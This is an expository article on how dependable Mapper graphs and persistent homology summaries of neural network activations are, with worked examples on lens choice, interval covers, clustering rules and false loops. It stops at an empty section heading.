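# How reliable are Mapper graphs and persistence summaries of neural network activations?

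## What Mapper and persistent homology compute from activations

Topological data analysis describes the shape of a set of data points, such as how many separate pieces it has, where it branches and whether it forms loops. Two of its methods, Mapper and persistent homology, recur in research on neural networks. Mapper turns the points into a graph that a person can look at. Persistent homology lists the pieces and holes in the data, with the range of distances over which each exists. Researchers apply both methods to the internal states of trained networks, hoping that the shape of those states reflects how the network has organised what it learned. In *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) sorted work applying topological data analysis to neural networks into four areas and found the most contributions in the one covering internal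 representations and activations.

Mapper and persistent homology produce output for any set of points, even random ones. A branch in a Mapper graph or a loop in a persistence summary therefore can't establish a claim about the network by itself, and judging such a claim requires knowing what the two methods compute.

### From a network to a cloud of points

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant and applies a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer of 512 neurons thus turns one input into a list of 512 numbers, called an activation vector, which is a point in 512-dimensional space. The vectors from the same layer for many inputs form an activation cloud, with one point per input or token.

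Collecting the cloud already involves decisions, because an image network evaluates each neuron at many positions in the picture, so one image yields many vectors. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) built *TopoAct*, a tool for exploring activations with Mapper. They ran 300,000 images, 300 from each of 1,000 classes, through the classifier InceptionV1. For each image they picked one position at random, away from the edges, which gave them 300,000 vectors per layer. In a layer with a 14 by 14 grid of positions, keeping the whole grid would have given them almost 59 million vectors, but from the same 300,000 images.

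Language models produce a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so the analyst must choose which to keep. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier of offensive tweets. They took one vector of 1,024 numbers per tweet, from the last layer, at a marker token that feeds the classification. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied how language models represent the days of the week, using the vector at the weekday's own token. They averaged over many prompts to get seven points, one per day, in one analysis, and used 49,678 excerpts of natural text in another. Both sets of points concern the same concept in the same model, but they would give a topological method very different inputs.

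The shape of a cloud of activation vectors plausibly reflects how the network treats its inputs. If the network treats some inputs alike, their vectors should lie close together and form a cluster. If it starts to tell two kinds of input apart, the cloud may fork. Rathore and colleagues interpret branches this way, for instance a fork between animal legs and human faces. Loops suggest cyclic quantities, and Gupta and colleagues list earlier reports of circular arrangements for weekdays, months and modular arithmetic. A two-dimensional plot can hide all these shapes, because squeezing hundreds of dimensions into two pushes distant points on top of one another. Mapper also reduces the data to a low-dimensional function, but it clusters points by their distances in the original space.

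### Mapper on twelve points

*Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson, 2007) introduced Mapper and included a circle as one of its illustrations. A smaller version, which can be worked out by hand, has twelve points on a circle of radius 1, spaced like the hours on a clock face.

Mapper sorts the data using a lens, a function that gives each point a number. Here the lens is height. The point at 12 o'clock has height 1, the points at 1 and 11 have height 0.87, those at 2 and 10 have 0.5, and those at 3 and 9 have 0. The lower half repeats these values with a minus sign.

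1. Divide the range of the lens into overlapping intervals, which together form the cover. Here there are three: [-1, -0.2], [-0.6, 0.6] and [0.2, 1]. Neighbouring intervals share a stretch of length 0.4.
2. Assign every point to each interval that contains its height. The points at 2 and 10 o'clock belong to both the middle and the top interval, and those at 4 and 8 to both the middle and the bottom one.
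3. Cluster the points within each interval separately. The rule here is single linkage with a threshold of 0.6: join any two points closer than 0.6, and count everything connected through such joins as one cluster. Adjacent hours lie 0.518 apart, so they join. Hours two steps apart lie at distance 1, so they do not join directly.
4. Draw one node per cluster, and an edge between two nodes whenever their clusters have a point in common.

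| Interval of heights | Hours inside it | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 | 10, 11, 12, 1, 2 | one: 10–11–12–1–2 |
| -0.6 to 0.6 | 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 | two: 2–3–4 and 8–9–10 |
| -1 to -0.2 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | one: 4–5–6–7–8 |

The third step, clustering, matters in the middle interval. The points at 3 and 9 o'clock have the same height, so the lens alone cannot separate them. But they lie 2 apart in the plane, so clustering puts them into different nodes. The top cluster shares the point at 2 o'clock with the right-hand cluster and the point at 10 o'clock with the left-hand one. The bottom cluster shares 4 o'clock with the right and 8 o'clock with the left. The Mapper graph therefore has four nodes and four edges, which form one loop.

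An activation study follows the same steps with larger numbers. Rathore and colleagues used the length of the activation vector as the lens and covered its range with 70 intervals. The number of intervals is called the resolution, and the fraction that neighbouring intervals share is called the overlap, or gain. Chazal and Michel (2017), in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, instead use "resolution" for the length of an interval, so a higher resolution for them means fewer intervals.

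### The Reeb graph and the counting of loops

Mapper works on a finite set of points and approximates the Reeb graph, which is defined for continuous shapes. Given a shape and a lens, a level set is all the points where the lens has one particular value. Collapsing each connected piece of each level set to a single point gives the Reeb graph.

For the full circle with height as the lens, the level set at any height strictly between -1 and 1 is two separate points, one on the left and one on the right. Neither point needs collapsing, so the Reeb graph is again a loop, with two arcs that meet at the top and the bottom. For a filled disc, each level set is one horizontal segment that collapses to a point, so the Reeb graph is a line. Mapper replaces the exact height with an interval of heights, and each connected piece with a cluster. Singh and colleagues describe clustering as the statistical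 counterpart of splitting a space into its connected parts.

The usual count of loops in a graph is the cycle rank:

cycle rank = edges − nodes + connected components.

For the twelve points this gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. The count is easy to misread because the graph is only part of what Mapper can produce. The full output is a simplicial complex, made of nodes, edges, filled triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. When three clusters share a data point, the complex contains a filled triangle between their nodes. The graph keeps only the three sides, so the triangle adds a loop to the cycle rank even though the complex has no hole there.

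A Mapper graph can have loops that the data do not. Singh and colleagues give an example cover that divides the range from 0 to 2 into four intervals of length 1 that overlap by two thirds: [0, 1], [0.33, 1.33], [0.66, 1.66] and [1, 2]. If points lie densely along a straight segment of length 2, with none exactly at position 1, and position is the lens, each interval contains one cluster. Every pair of clusters shares points except the first and the last, so the graph has four nodes and five edges, and its cycle rank is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. The full complex fills both triangles, which removes both loops.

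Chazal and Michel state that this cannot happen with a single lens, regular intervals and an overlap below 50%, because no point then lies in more than two intervals. Three clusters therefore never share a point, and the full complex is itself a graph. This no longer holds with two lenses, because a cover of overlapping rectangles has regions where four of them meet. For this reason, Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026), in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, treat cycle rank as a measure of how complicated the graph is and do not expect it to equal the number of holes in the data.

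### Persistent homology on a square

Persistent homology needs no lens or cover. Its most common form uses only the distances between points, through the Vietoris-Rips construction. At a given scale, this construction joins every two points whose distance is at most that scale. It fills in a triangle once all three sides are present, a tetrahedron once all six edges are present, and so on in higher dimensions. As the scale grows from zero, the persistence diagram records when each feature appears (its birth) and when it disappears (its death). The H0 part of the diagram lists connected components, and the H1 part lists loops. Some researchers draw each feature as a horizontal bar from birth to death. *Barcodes* (Ghrist, 2008), an early survey of the subject, describes this display.

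The four corners of a square with side 1 are four separate components at scale 0. When the scale reaches 1, all four sides appear together and enclose a loop, and three of the components merge into the fourth, which never dies. When the scale reaches 1.414, the length of the diagonals, every pair of corners is connected, the triangles fill in, and the loop disappears. H1 therefore contains one entry, with birth 1, death 1.414 and lifetime 0.414.

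Conventions for measuring scale also differ. Some constructions grow a ball around each point and record the radius, and two balls touch when the radius is half the distance between their centres. Chazal and Michel relate the radius and distance scales by this factor of two. On the radius scale the same loop runs from 0.5 to 0.707, so lifetimes from two programs can be compared only after checking which convention each one uses.

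The twelve clock points give a longer-lived loop. It appears at 0.518, when adjacent hours connect, and lasts until 1.732, the side of the triangle between 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, because no triangle with shorter sides covers the centre of the circle. Mapper and persistent homology both find the loop. The Mapper graph shows which points lie on which part of the loop but does not give its scale. The persistence diagram gives the scale, though by itself it does not assign points to parts.

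### Distances between clouds and between diagrams

Checking whether a small change in the data causes a small change in the result requires a distance between point clouds and a distance between diagrams. The usual choice for clouds is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either cloud to the nearest point of the other. The usual choice for diagrams is the bottleneck distance. Each way of matching the features of one diagram with those of the other has a largest shift in birth or death, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest value of this largest shift over all matchings. A feature may also be left unmatched, which counts as a shift of half its lifetime, the amount its birth and death must each move to meet.

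If we enlarge the square to side 1.1 around the same centre, each corner moves by 0.071, which is the Hausdorff distance between the old and new sets of corners. The loop is now born at 1.1 and dies at 1.556. Its birth has moved by 0.1 and its death by 0.141, a tenth of the old diagonal. The bottleneck distance between the two H1 diagrams is the larger of the two shifts, 0.141.

A fifth point added at the centre of the original square lies 0.707 from every corner, so the Hausdorff distance between the two point sets is 0.707. At scale 1, when the sides appear, the four small triangles around the centre fill in and no loop forms. The original square's loop then has nothing to match, and the bottleneck distance in H1 is half that loop's lifetime, 0.207. Adding a single point can thus remove a feature. It can also determine the Hausdorff distance, which is large between two clouds that are identical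 except for one stray vector far from the other 299,999.

### What "reliable" can mean

A branch or loop can be reliable in several senses, and evidence about one may not settle the others.

A feature may depend on the analyst's settings or on the sample. To test the settings, the analyst keeps the cloud fixed, changes the lens, the intervals or the clustering rule a little, and checks whether the feature is still there. Singh and colleagues proposed a similar check in 2007, which was to build the graph at several levels of coarseness and regard features that persist across them as less likely to be artifacts. To test the sample, the analyst keeps the settings fixed and draws new inputs. In the clock example, each edge depends on one shared point, so a sample that misses 2 o'clock breaks the ring, and the cycle rank falls from 1 to 0. Sen and colleagues introduced the terms "empirical stability"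 for robustness to settings and "statistical stability" for robustness to new data. Small noise should be treated separately from resampling, because moving every point slightly keeps the Hausdorff distance small, whereas a new sample may leave a gap or add an outlier.

All of these checks detect volatility, where a result changes when data or settings change slightly, but not bias, where a result is stable but wrong. Sen and colleagues draw this distinction, and one of their experiments produced a result that was relatively stable but wrong. They sampled points from a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral, with a hole cut in it. Persistent homology finds two loops there, one from the hole and one from the spiral. They also ran Ball Mapper, a variant that uses no lens, covers the cloud with balls of equal radius and joins balls that share points. Over a range of radii and noise levels,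 its graph had between 339 and 482 independent loops. Yet when they redrew the sample 50 times, Ball Mapper's loop count varied the least of the three methods they compared. Its standard deviation was 8.8% of the mean, compared with 14.9% for conventional Mapper and 37.1% for F-mapper, a variant with soft interval boundaries whose counts ranged from 1 to 6.

The most repeatable method therefore gave the count furthest from the true value. The count was too high partly because it is a cycle rank, which includes every triangle between mutually overlapping balls. This test used one synthetic shape with hand-picked settings, so it is weak evidence about which variant is best in general, but it does show that a repeatable result can be wrong.

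A less obvious bias arises when the feature is present in the data but needs no special explanation. Topaz (2026), in *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims*, considers a single elongated cloud without any subgroups. Points at one end have different neighbours and different average values from points at the other end, so Mapper produces groups that look distinct, and it does so with every new sample. To test whether an observed structure exceeds this, researchers need a null model, which is a rule for generating data that lack the claimed structure, and they need to run the same analysis on the generated data. Among ten published Mapper studies from various fields, Topaz found only one that compared its graph with any null model.

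Even a feature that passes such a test may not be something the network learned. Photographs of dogs already resemble one another in their pixels, so a cluster of dog images among the activations may come from the input. The network may also not use a feature in the way its shape suggests. The weekday ring is the best-examined case. Gupta and colleagues drew a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday averages in the language model Llama-3.1-8B and moved an early-layer activation around it in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, as expected if the weekdays were seven separate states.

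They also tested whether positions between the days on the ring encode the time of day, as earlier work had suggested. Mentioning a clock time shifted the weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted, but an equal push off the ring, along the direction that separates late from early hours, moved the prediction by one to two hours. A loop in a persistence diagram of these activations would correctly record that seven clusters lie in a circle, but it would not be evidence that the model uses the positions between them.

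## Choosing the lens

Mapper approximates the Reeb graph of a shape under one lens, so the lens determines which features can appear in the graph. If the Reeb graph for a given lens lacks one of the shape's loops, collecting more points will not recover it. The review *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) describes this dependence as part of what defines the method.

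### The two loops of a torus

A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube. Suppose the torus stands upright like a wheel, the tube has radius 1, and the middle of the tube lies 2 units from the centre of the hole. With height as the lens, the values run from -3 to 3, and the hole occupies the heights from -1 to 1.

Below -1, a horizontal slice meets the surface in one closed curve, which the Reeb graph collapses to a point. Between -1 and 1, the slice cuts the ring on both sides of the hole, giving two closed curves and so two points. Above 1 there is one curve again. The Reeb graph is therefore a line that splits at -1 and rejoins at 1, and its single loop follows the long way round the ring. The loop round the tube is missing because the slice at height 0 consists of two such loops, and the Reeb graph shrinks each to a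 point.

If the same torus lies flat on a table, heights run only from -1 to 1. A slice between those heights gives two concentric circles, one on the inner side of the tube and one on the outer side. The Reeb graph is again a single loop, but it now captures the loop round the tube instead of the long loop. Two analysts could therefore both correctly report one loop while referring to different loops.

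Carrière and Oudot (2015), in *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper*, proved a general version of this. A Reeb graph's features are a subset of those the shape has under the chosen lens. The graph omits some loops and every enclosed cavity, such as the hollow inside the tube. They call Mapper a "pixelized" Reeb graph, which can lose more features if its intervals are too coarse.

### A circle under the norm lens

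Rathore and colleagues used each vector's norm, its distance from the origin, as the lens. This lens fails on the twelve clock points because they all have norm 1. They fall into the same interval, single linkage joins them into one cluster, and the Mapper graph is a single node.

Now move the whole circle 2 units up. The norm is 3 at 12 o'clock, 2.65 at 2 and 10, 2.24 at 3 and 9, 1.73 at 4 and 8, and 1 at 6 o'clock. Three intervals of the same lengths as before, with the same clustering rule, give this result:

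| Interval of norms | Hours inside it | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 to 3 | 9, 10, 11, 12, 1, 2, 3 | one: 9–10–11–12–1–2–3 |
| 1.4 to 2.6 | 3, 4, 8, 9 | two: 3–4 and 8–9 |
| 1 to 1.8 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | one: 4–5–6–7–8 |

Neighbouring clusters share the points at 3, 4, 8 and 9 o'clock, so the graph has four nodes, four edges and one loop. The move changed the lens values but not the distances between points, so the persistence diagram stayed the same. Centring the data, a common preparatory step that subtracts the average vector from every point, moves the circle back to the origin and reduces the graph to one node again.

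Even a shift of 0.01 would restore the loop here, because the analyst fits the intervals to the lens's range, in this case 0.99 to 1.01. In real data, random variation in the radius would be much larger than this difference. Each interval would then hold a thin ring of points from all round the circle, and a dense sample would give a chain of nodes with no loop. When Rathore and colleagues introduce Mapper, they recover the loop of a noisy circle by using distance from its lowest point as the lens, whereas distance from the centre would have missed it.

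The same problem can arise inside a network. Many networks contain normalisation steps that give every activation vector about the same norm. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A vector of 1,024 entries then has norm 32, the square root of 1,024, for practically any input. A norm lens takes almost the same value for all activations at that point, so software that fits its intervals between the smallest and largest values would be sorting the points by numerical noise.

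Networks usually multiply each entry by a learned weight straight afterwards, which makes the norms differ again, but in a way that depends on those weights. Centring the cloud also gives the lens a range of values, because the norm then measures distance from the average activation. Analysts who use a norm lens should report where in the network the vectors come from and whether they were centred, and should plot the lens values before building a graph. Rathore and colleagues plotted them for InceptionV1 and found bell-shaped distributions with long tails and reasonably large variance, so their lens had a range to divide into intervals.

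### What the common lenses show and hide

A norm lens suits questions about how strongly a layer responds. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022) applies one to ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 50,000 training images. At layer 16, nodes with low norms contained a mixture of classes, and branches of higher norm extended from them, each containing a single class. This separation was weaker in earlier layers. The graph shows differences between vectors of equal norm only if the clustering step separates them.

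Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud varies most, and the position of each point along that direction can serve as a lens. It is a reasonable choice for finding a gradual change that dominates the data. Moving the cloud has no effect because the method centres the data first, but rescaling the coordinates does. A single neuron whose activations vary far more than the rest can determine the direction, and structure along directions of small variance may go unnoticed. If two directions have nearly equal variance, a new sample may swap their order, and the same component would then give a different lens.

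A density lens sorts points by how crowded their surroundings are. If a sparse region joins two crowded groups, the high-density intervals contain two clusters and the low-density ones contain a single cluster that links them, so the graph forks. Density is less useful for following a path of evenly spread points. The clock points, for example, all have the same density, so they collapse to one node wherever the circle lies.

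Eccentricity measures how far a point lies from the rest of the data. One common version is the average distance to all other points:

eccentricity of point i = (1 / (n − 1)) × the sum of the distances from i to the other n − 1 points.

This lens separates the edge of a cloud from its middle and can reveal arms that extend from a centre. It cannot order points that are equally far from the middle. With straight-line distance, every clock point has eccentricity 1.38, so the loop is lost again, and shifting the circle does not restore it.

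The name also covers several different functions. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) averages Manhattan distances, which add up the differences in each coordinate. Rair and colleagues took the largest cosine distance from each tweet to any training tweet, where cosine distance compares the directions of vectors. A single unusual training example can change a maximum a lot but barely changes an average, so a study needs to give its formula.

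### Lenses built from labels

Some lenses use information about classes, for example by measuring each point's distance to the average activation of a class or its position along the line between two class averages. Such a lens can show which inputs lie between two classes and whether they form one bridge or several. It also risks circularity, because a lens that sorts points by class tends to produce nodes that each contain one class, and an analyst may then present those nodes as evidence that the network separates the classes.

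A calculation with random data shows how strong this effect can be. If we draw 1,024 points from a single round Gaussian cloud in 1,024 dimensions and randomly label half of them A and the rest B, the two groups lie about two standard deviations apart on the line between their averages. This happens because each point contributed to the average of its own class. A cut halfway between the averages puts about 84% of the points on the correct side, but for new points with random labels it does no better than chance.

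Rair and colleagues avoided this error by building their graphs from test data and computing all lens statistics, including the class averages used in one lens, from training data only. This removes the artificial separation, but some circularity remains. If test points still separate by class, the class averages generalise to new inputs, which ordinary test accuracy would already suggest. The graph adds information only when it shows structure that the lens did not impose, such as one class splitting into several groups at the same lens value.

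Using a trained classifier's output as the lens raises a similar problem. *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (Xenopoulos, Nonato and colleagues, 2022) used predicted probability as the lens to compare methods of scoring how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Each point was a vector of these scores. Predicted probability suits that purpose because the question is how explanations relate to predictions. But a study might use the same lens on activations and then report node purity, the share of a node's points that have its most common predicted label. With two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, every interval entirely above or below 0.5 contains only one predicted label, so its nodes are 100% pure regardless of the shape of the activations. A confident classifier also places most inputs near 0 or 1, which leaves few points in the intervals between.

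Labels not used in the lens provide a better check. Topaz notes that published Mapper studies usually validate their groups against external labels or domain knowledge. Such a match can show that the groups are meaningful, but not that the graph has more structure than a single cloud of points would produce.

### Three lenses on the Swiss roll

Sen and colleagues compared three lenses on the Swiss roll with a hole, keeping the other settings constant. They scored each result with the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of cluster quality. Each point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is the average score over all points. A value near 1 means the clusters are compact and well separated, and a negative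 value means points tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

| Lens | Conventional Mapper | F-mapper |
|---|---|---|
| Height (position along the roll's axis) | -0.049 | -0.043 |
| First principal component | -0.063 | -0.053 |
| First coordinate | -0.117 | -0.060 |

Height scores best for both methods, but all six scores are poor and the differences are small. In a separate comparison of datasets, conventional Mapper scored 0.018 on the same roll, 0.067 above its height score in the table. That difference is about as large as the gap between its best and worst lenses, so the ranking is weak evidence for preferring one lens, even on cluster quality alone.

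The silhouette coefficient is not evidence about which lens gives the right topology. The Swiss roll is a continuous sheet, so any division into clusters must cut through places where points on both sides are close together. A graph that breaks the sheet into small, compact fragments can therefore score higher than a correct one. The coefficient also does not account for edges. Mapper's clusters overlap, and Sen and colleagues had to assign each point to the single node with the nearest centre before they could compute the score, which left no shared points and therefore no edges or loops. When they chose F-mapper's settings by silhouette score, the resulting graph fell into disconnected pieces.

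A topological comparison needs a separate reference for each lens. According to Sen and colleagues, the Reeb graph for height has one loop, although persistent homology detects two in the same points. Each slice at a fixed height is a whole spiral, which the Reeb graph collapses to a single point except where the hole cuts the spiral in two. The hole therefore appears as a loop in the graph, but the spiral doesn't. A height-lens graph with one loop is correct and shouldn't be marked down for missing the second.

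### Fixing the lens and reporting several

Rathore and colleagues and Sen and colleagues describe the choice of lens as an open problem, so an analyst can try many lenses and keep the most striking graph. Belton and Schnider (2026), in *The Inverse Mapper Problem for Two-Dimensional Data*, note that any graph can be a Mapper graph when the lens assigns three numbers to each point. Topaz cites a stronger result, that for any dataset and any target graph, some choice of Mapper parameters produces that graph. A graph chosen after an unrestricted search may therefore depend more on the search than on the data.

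Practical searches are narrower, but they still produce false findings. Suppose each lens has a 5% chance of showing an impressive branch in data that has no branches. If the results were independent, trying 20 lenses would produce at least one such branch 64% of the time. Lenses applied to the same data usually give related results, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Topaz's null test does not correct for this, because it recomputes the chosen lens on every simulated dataset but does not account for how the analyst chose it. Choosing the lens before looking at any graph, for a reason connected with the question, removes this source of error.

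Reporting several lenses shows how far a finding depends on the choice of lens. A feature that appears under only one lens can still be real, since the upright and the flat torus show different loops that both exist. Agreement is persuasive only if the lenses really differ. In a centred cloud, for example, a point's average squared distance to the others always increases with its norm. A norm lens and an eccentricity lens based on that distance therefore put the points in the same order, and their agreement adds little evidence. Random directions are useful baselines, and Rair and colleagues included two. If a branch appears just as clearly along random directions, what the chosen lens measures does not explain it.

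When Mapper is used for exploration, the lens should not be fixed in advance, because that would prevent the discoveries the tool is meant to produce. For example, nobody knew beforehand which lens would show a fork between animal legs and human faces. Rathore and colleagues present some of their results as help in generating hypotheses. But a feature found through exploration needs to be confirmed on data that was not used in the search.

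For that step, the analyst writes down the lens, the other settings and the feature to look for, then draws new inputs and runs the analysis once. The inputs must be newly sampled images or texts, because further positions or tokens from the old ones are not independent of them. The analyst keeps any part of the lens that was computed from earlier data, such as a mean, a principal direction or a class average, at its earlier value. The analyst should also predict which inputs will lie on which branch, because a branch made of different inputs would not confirm the original finding. New data does not help if the lens hides the feature. A norm lens, for example, gives every point on a centred circle the same value, so a missing loop counts as evidence only if the lens could have shown it.

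## Choosing the cover and the clustering rule

After choosing the lens, an analyst has to set the number of intervals, their overlap and the rule that groups points within each interval. A poor choice can make the Mapper graph miss loops in the Reeb graph or add extra ones.

### Changing one setting on the clock

Mapper produced a ring of four nodes from the twelve clock points, using height as the lens, the intervals [-1, -0.2], [-0.6, 0.6] and [0.2, 1] as the cover, and single linkage at a distance of 0.6 as the clustering rule. Each row below changes only one of these settings.

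| Change | Nodes | Edges | Components | Cycle rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals [-1, -0.3], [-0.4, 0.4], [0.3, 1] | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Clustering distance 1.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clustering distance 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

The new intervals overlap only at heights from 0.3 to 0.4 and from -0.4 to -0.3, where there are no clock points. Mapper still finds four clusters (top, bottom, left and right), but it draws an edge only between clusters that share a point, so the four nodes remain isolated.

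At a clustering distance of 1.8, the points at 2 and 10 o'clock join because they are 1.73 apart. This merges the left and right sides of the middle interval into one cluster, so the graph is a path from top to bottom. At 0.5, no points join, because even adjacent hours are 0.518 apart. Four of the points belong to two intervals each, so the twelve points produce 16 single-point nodes, and each of the four edges connects two copies of the same point.

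The loop is present at every clustering distance from 0.518 to just below 1.732, the same scales at which it is born and dies in the persistence diagram. This match depends on the choice of intervals. If the middle interval contains only 3 and 9 o'clock, these two points stay in separate clusters until the clustering distance reaches 2.

In real data, every overlap must also contain enough points. Suppose an analyst covers a ring with 40 overlapping intervals, and each overlap holds three points on average on each side of the ring. Each side of an overlap then has about a 5% chance of being empty. The ring can break at 78 places, two for each of the 39 overlaps, so it stays unbroken in only about 2% of samples. With five intervals and the same data, each place would hold about 24 points, and a break would be very unlikely. A larger overlap also helps, but above 50% it adds triangles that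 inflate the cycle rank.

### How narrow intervals create loops

Narrow intervals can also produce loops in the Mapper graph when the data have none. For example, a sample from a filled square might lie on a staggered grid with rows at heights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The even rows have points at horizontal positions 0, 2 and 4, and the odd rows have points at 1 and 3. If the sample misses the point in the centre of the square, twelve points remain. Diagonal neighbours lie 1.41 apart, and points in the same row lie at least 2 apart. The lens is height, and single linkage joins points closer than 1.5.

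- Two intervals that cover three rows each, and share the middle row, give two nodes and one edge. The cycle rank is 0, which is correct.
- Four intervals that cover two rows each, and share one row with each neighbour, give six nodes and six edges. The top and bottom intervals hold one cluster each, but the two middle ones split into a left and a right cluster because the centre point is missing. The cycle rank is 1.
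- Five intervals that cover one row each give twelve isolated nodes and a cycle rank of 0.

A path connects the left and right halves of the middle rows in the full sample, but it runs through rows outside the interval, and Mapper clusters each interval separately. Wider intervals contain the path, so the missing point does not affect them.

The number of false loops can grow quickly. Suppose each of N intervals breaks into m clusters, and each cluster shares points with two clusters in the next interval. The graph then has mN nodes and 2m(N − 1) edges. If the graph is connected, its cycle rank, which is the number of independent loops, is m(N − 2) + 1. With 24 intervals and two clusters in each, the graph has 45 independent loops.

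Sen and colleagues observed such growth on the Swiss roll with a hole, using height as the lens. The correct cycle rank under this lens is 1.

| Intervals | Conventional Mapper | F-mapper |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 24 | 26 | 11 |
| 28 | 28 | 6 |
| 32 | 26 | 4 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 |

They call the growth a "topological explosion". They also say conventional Mapper's loop count rises steadily with resolution, but it falls to 18 at 40 intervals. Fragmentation is a likely reason, as in the staggered grid, because clusters that no longer share points cannot form loops. In a separate test on the same shape, the conventional Mapper graph broke into nine components at the highest resolution.

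Whether an interval is too sparse depends on both how many points it has and how far they spread out. The roll in this experiment has about 2,100 points, so each of the 24 intervals holds about 88 before counting the overlap. But each interval follows the whole spiral, which is about 89 units long. If 88 points fall at random along that length, four or five of the gaps between neighbours will typically exceed 3 units.

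F-mapper produced only two loops at 40 intervals, but it keeps the number of loops low by breaking the data apart. At 28 intervals its graph had 39 components, and on a noisy circle it sometimes missed the circle's only loop. Reports of cycle rank should also give the number of components, because a graph can have few loops just because it is fragmented.

The paper's counts also differ between experiments. In an illustration of conventional Mapper on the same roll, the cycle rank was 1 at 8 and 15 intervals and 11 at 25 intervals, whereas the comparison above found 26 at 24 intervals. Other settings may also have differed. Both experiments gave the correct count at low resolution and a far too high count above 20 intervals, but the exact numbers come from particular set-ups and cannot serve as a general threshold.

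### Ball Mapper and the choice of radius

Ball Mapper covers the point cloud with balls instead of using a lens and intervals, so its result depends on the ball radius. On a noisy circle of 1,000 points, Sen and colleagues found a cycle rank of 63 at a radius of 0.1, the correct 1 at 0.2, and 16 at 0.35. An analyst who increased the radius to remove false loops could easily go past the correct value and create new ones.

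They also ran the methods on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each a list of 64 numbers. Conventional Mapper and F-mapper both gave 12 components and one loop, while Ball Mapper gave a single component with a cycle rank of 11,054. The true topology of this dataset is unknown, so none of these counts can be checked, but they show how much the choice of variant matters in higher dimensions.

Sen and colleagues interpret the 11,054 loops as thousands of empty pockets in a sparse space. The cycle rank alone does not support this reading, because it also counts triangles that the full complex would fill in. If m balls all contain a common point, every pair shares an edge, and the graph has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 independent loops. For 150 balls that is 11,026, almost the observed number, although the full complex would have no holes. Computing the loops of the full complex would distinguish empty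 pockets from overlapping balls.

Ball Mapper has a stability guarantee, which Sen and colleagues take from the paper that introduced the method. If two point clouds lie within Hausdorff distance δ of each other, features of the full complex at radius ε correspond to features at radius 3ε + 2δ. For example, if ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, features at radius 0.2 correspond to features at radius 0.7. The guarantee therefore applies to features that persist across a large change in radius, and doesn't ensure that the cycle rank of one graph at one radius is stable.

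### What each clustering rule assumes about density

Intervals of equal length often contain very different numbers of points. The norms of InceptionV1's activation vectors, for example, follow a bell-shaped distribution with long tails. Suppose 300,000 values follow a normal curve and 70 intervals cover the range within four standard deviations of the mean. Ignoring overlap, the same clustering rule then has to work on about 13,700 points in a middle interval and about six in an interval at either end.

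Single linkage uses one distance everywhere. It finds the right pieces only if points in the same piece are connected by steps shorter than this distance and separate pieces lie further apart. A distance suited to the middle breaks one piece into many in the tails, where points are sparse, while a distance suited to the tails merges separate pieces in the middle. A few stray points between two groups can also form a chain that joins them.

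DBSCAN reduces the effect of stray points by requiring a minimum number of points within the chosen distance. A point that meets this minimum, counting itself, is a core point. Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and DBSCAN discards the remaining points as noise. On the clock with a distance of 0.6, a minimum of three leaves the four-node ring unchanged, but a minimum of four removes every node because no point has more than two neighbours. When density varies along the lens, DBSCAN can therefore delete the sparse end of a branch, whereas single linkage would break it into many small clusters. The deletion is not visible in a graph drawn without the discarded points, so a study should report how many points it discarded in each interval.

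HDBSCAN considers all distance thresholds and keeps the clusters that last over a wide range of densities, subject to a minimum cluster size. It can therefore find a dense and a sparse group in the same interval. But it runs separately in each interval, so it may split a group in one interval and keep it whole in the next. By default, common Python implementations also do not return all the points as one cluster, which suits Mapper poorly because many intervals should contain a single piece.

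Clustering rules with a fixed count, such as K-means with two clusters, always return that number of clusters. On the clock, K-means splits both the top and bottom intervals into a left and a right part. The middle interval already has two sides, so the graph becomes two separate paths of three nodes each instead of a ring. K-means can place 12 o'clock equally well on either side, so a tiny change in the data can move it. A fixed count prevents sparse intervals from producing extra clusters or vanishing, but it creates branches wherever an interval has fewer pieces than the fixed count.

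Ruscitti and McInnes (2024), in *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density*, tested DBSCAN and HDBSCAN on synthetic data with two components, a sparse one and a dense one containing a small loop. They counted a graph as correct if it had two components, one with a single loop, and tried 25 combinations of resolution and overlap. Standard Mapper with DBSCAN was correct for 3 of the 25. With HDBSCAN, they found no settings that produced a correct graph. Capturing the loop required narrow intervals, but these contained too few points from the sparse component.

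HDBSCAN did much better with a different cover, so the clustering rule and the cover have to be chosen together.

### Covers that follow the density of the data

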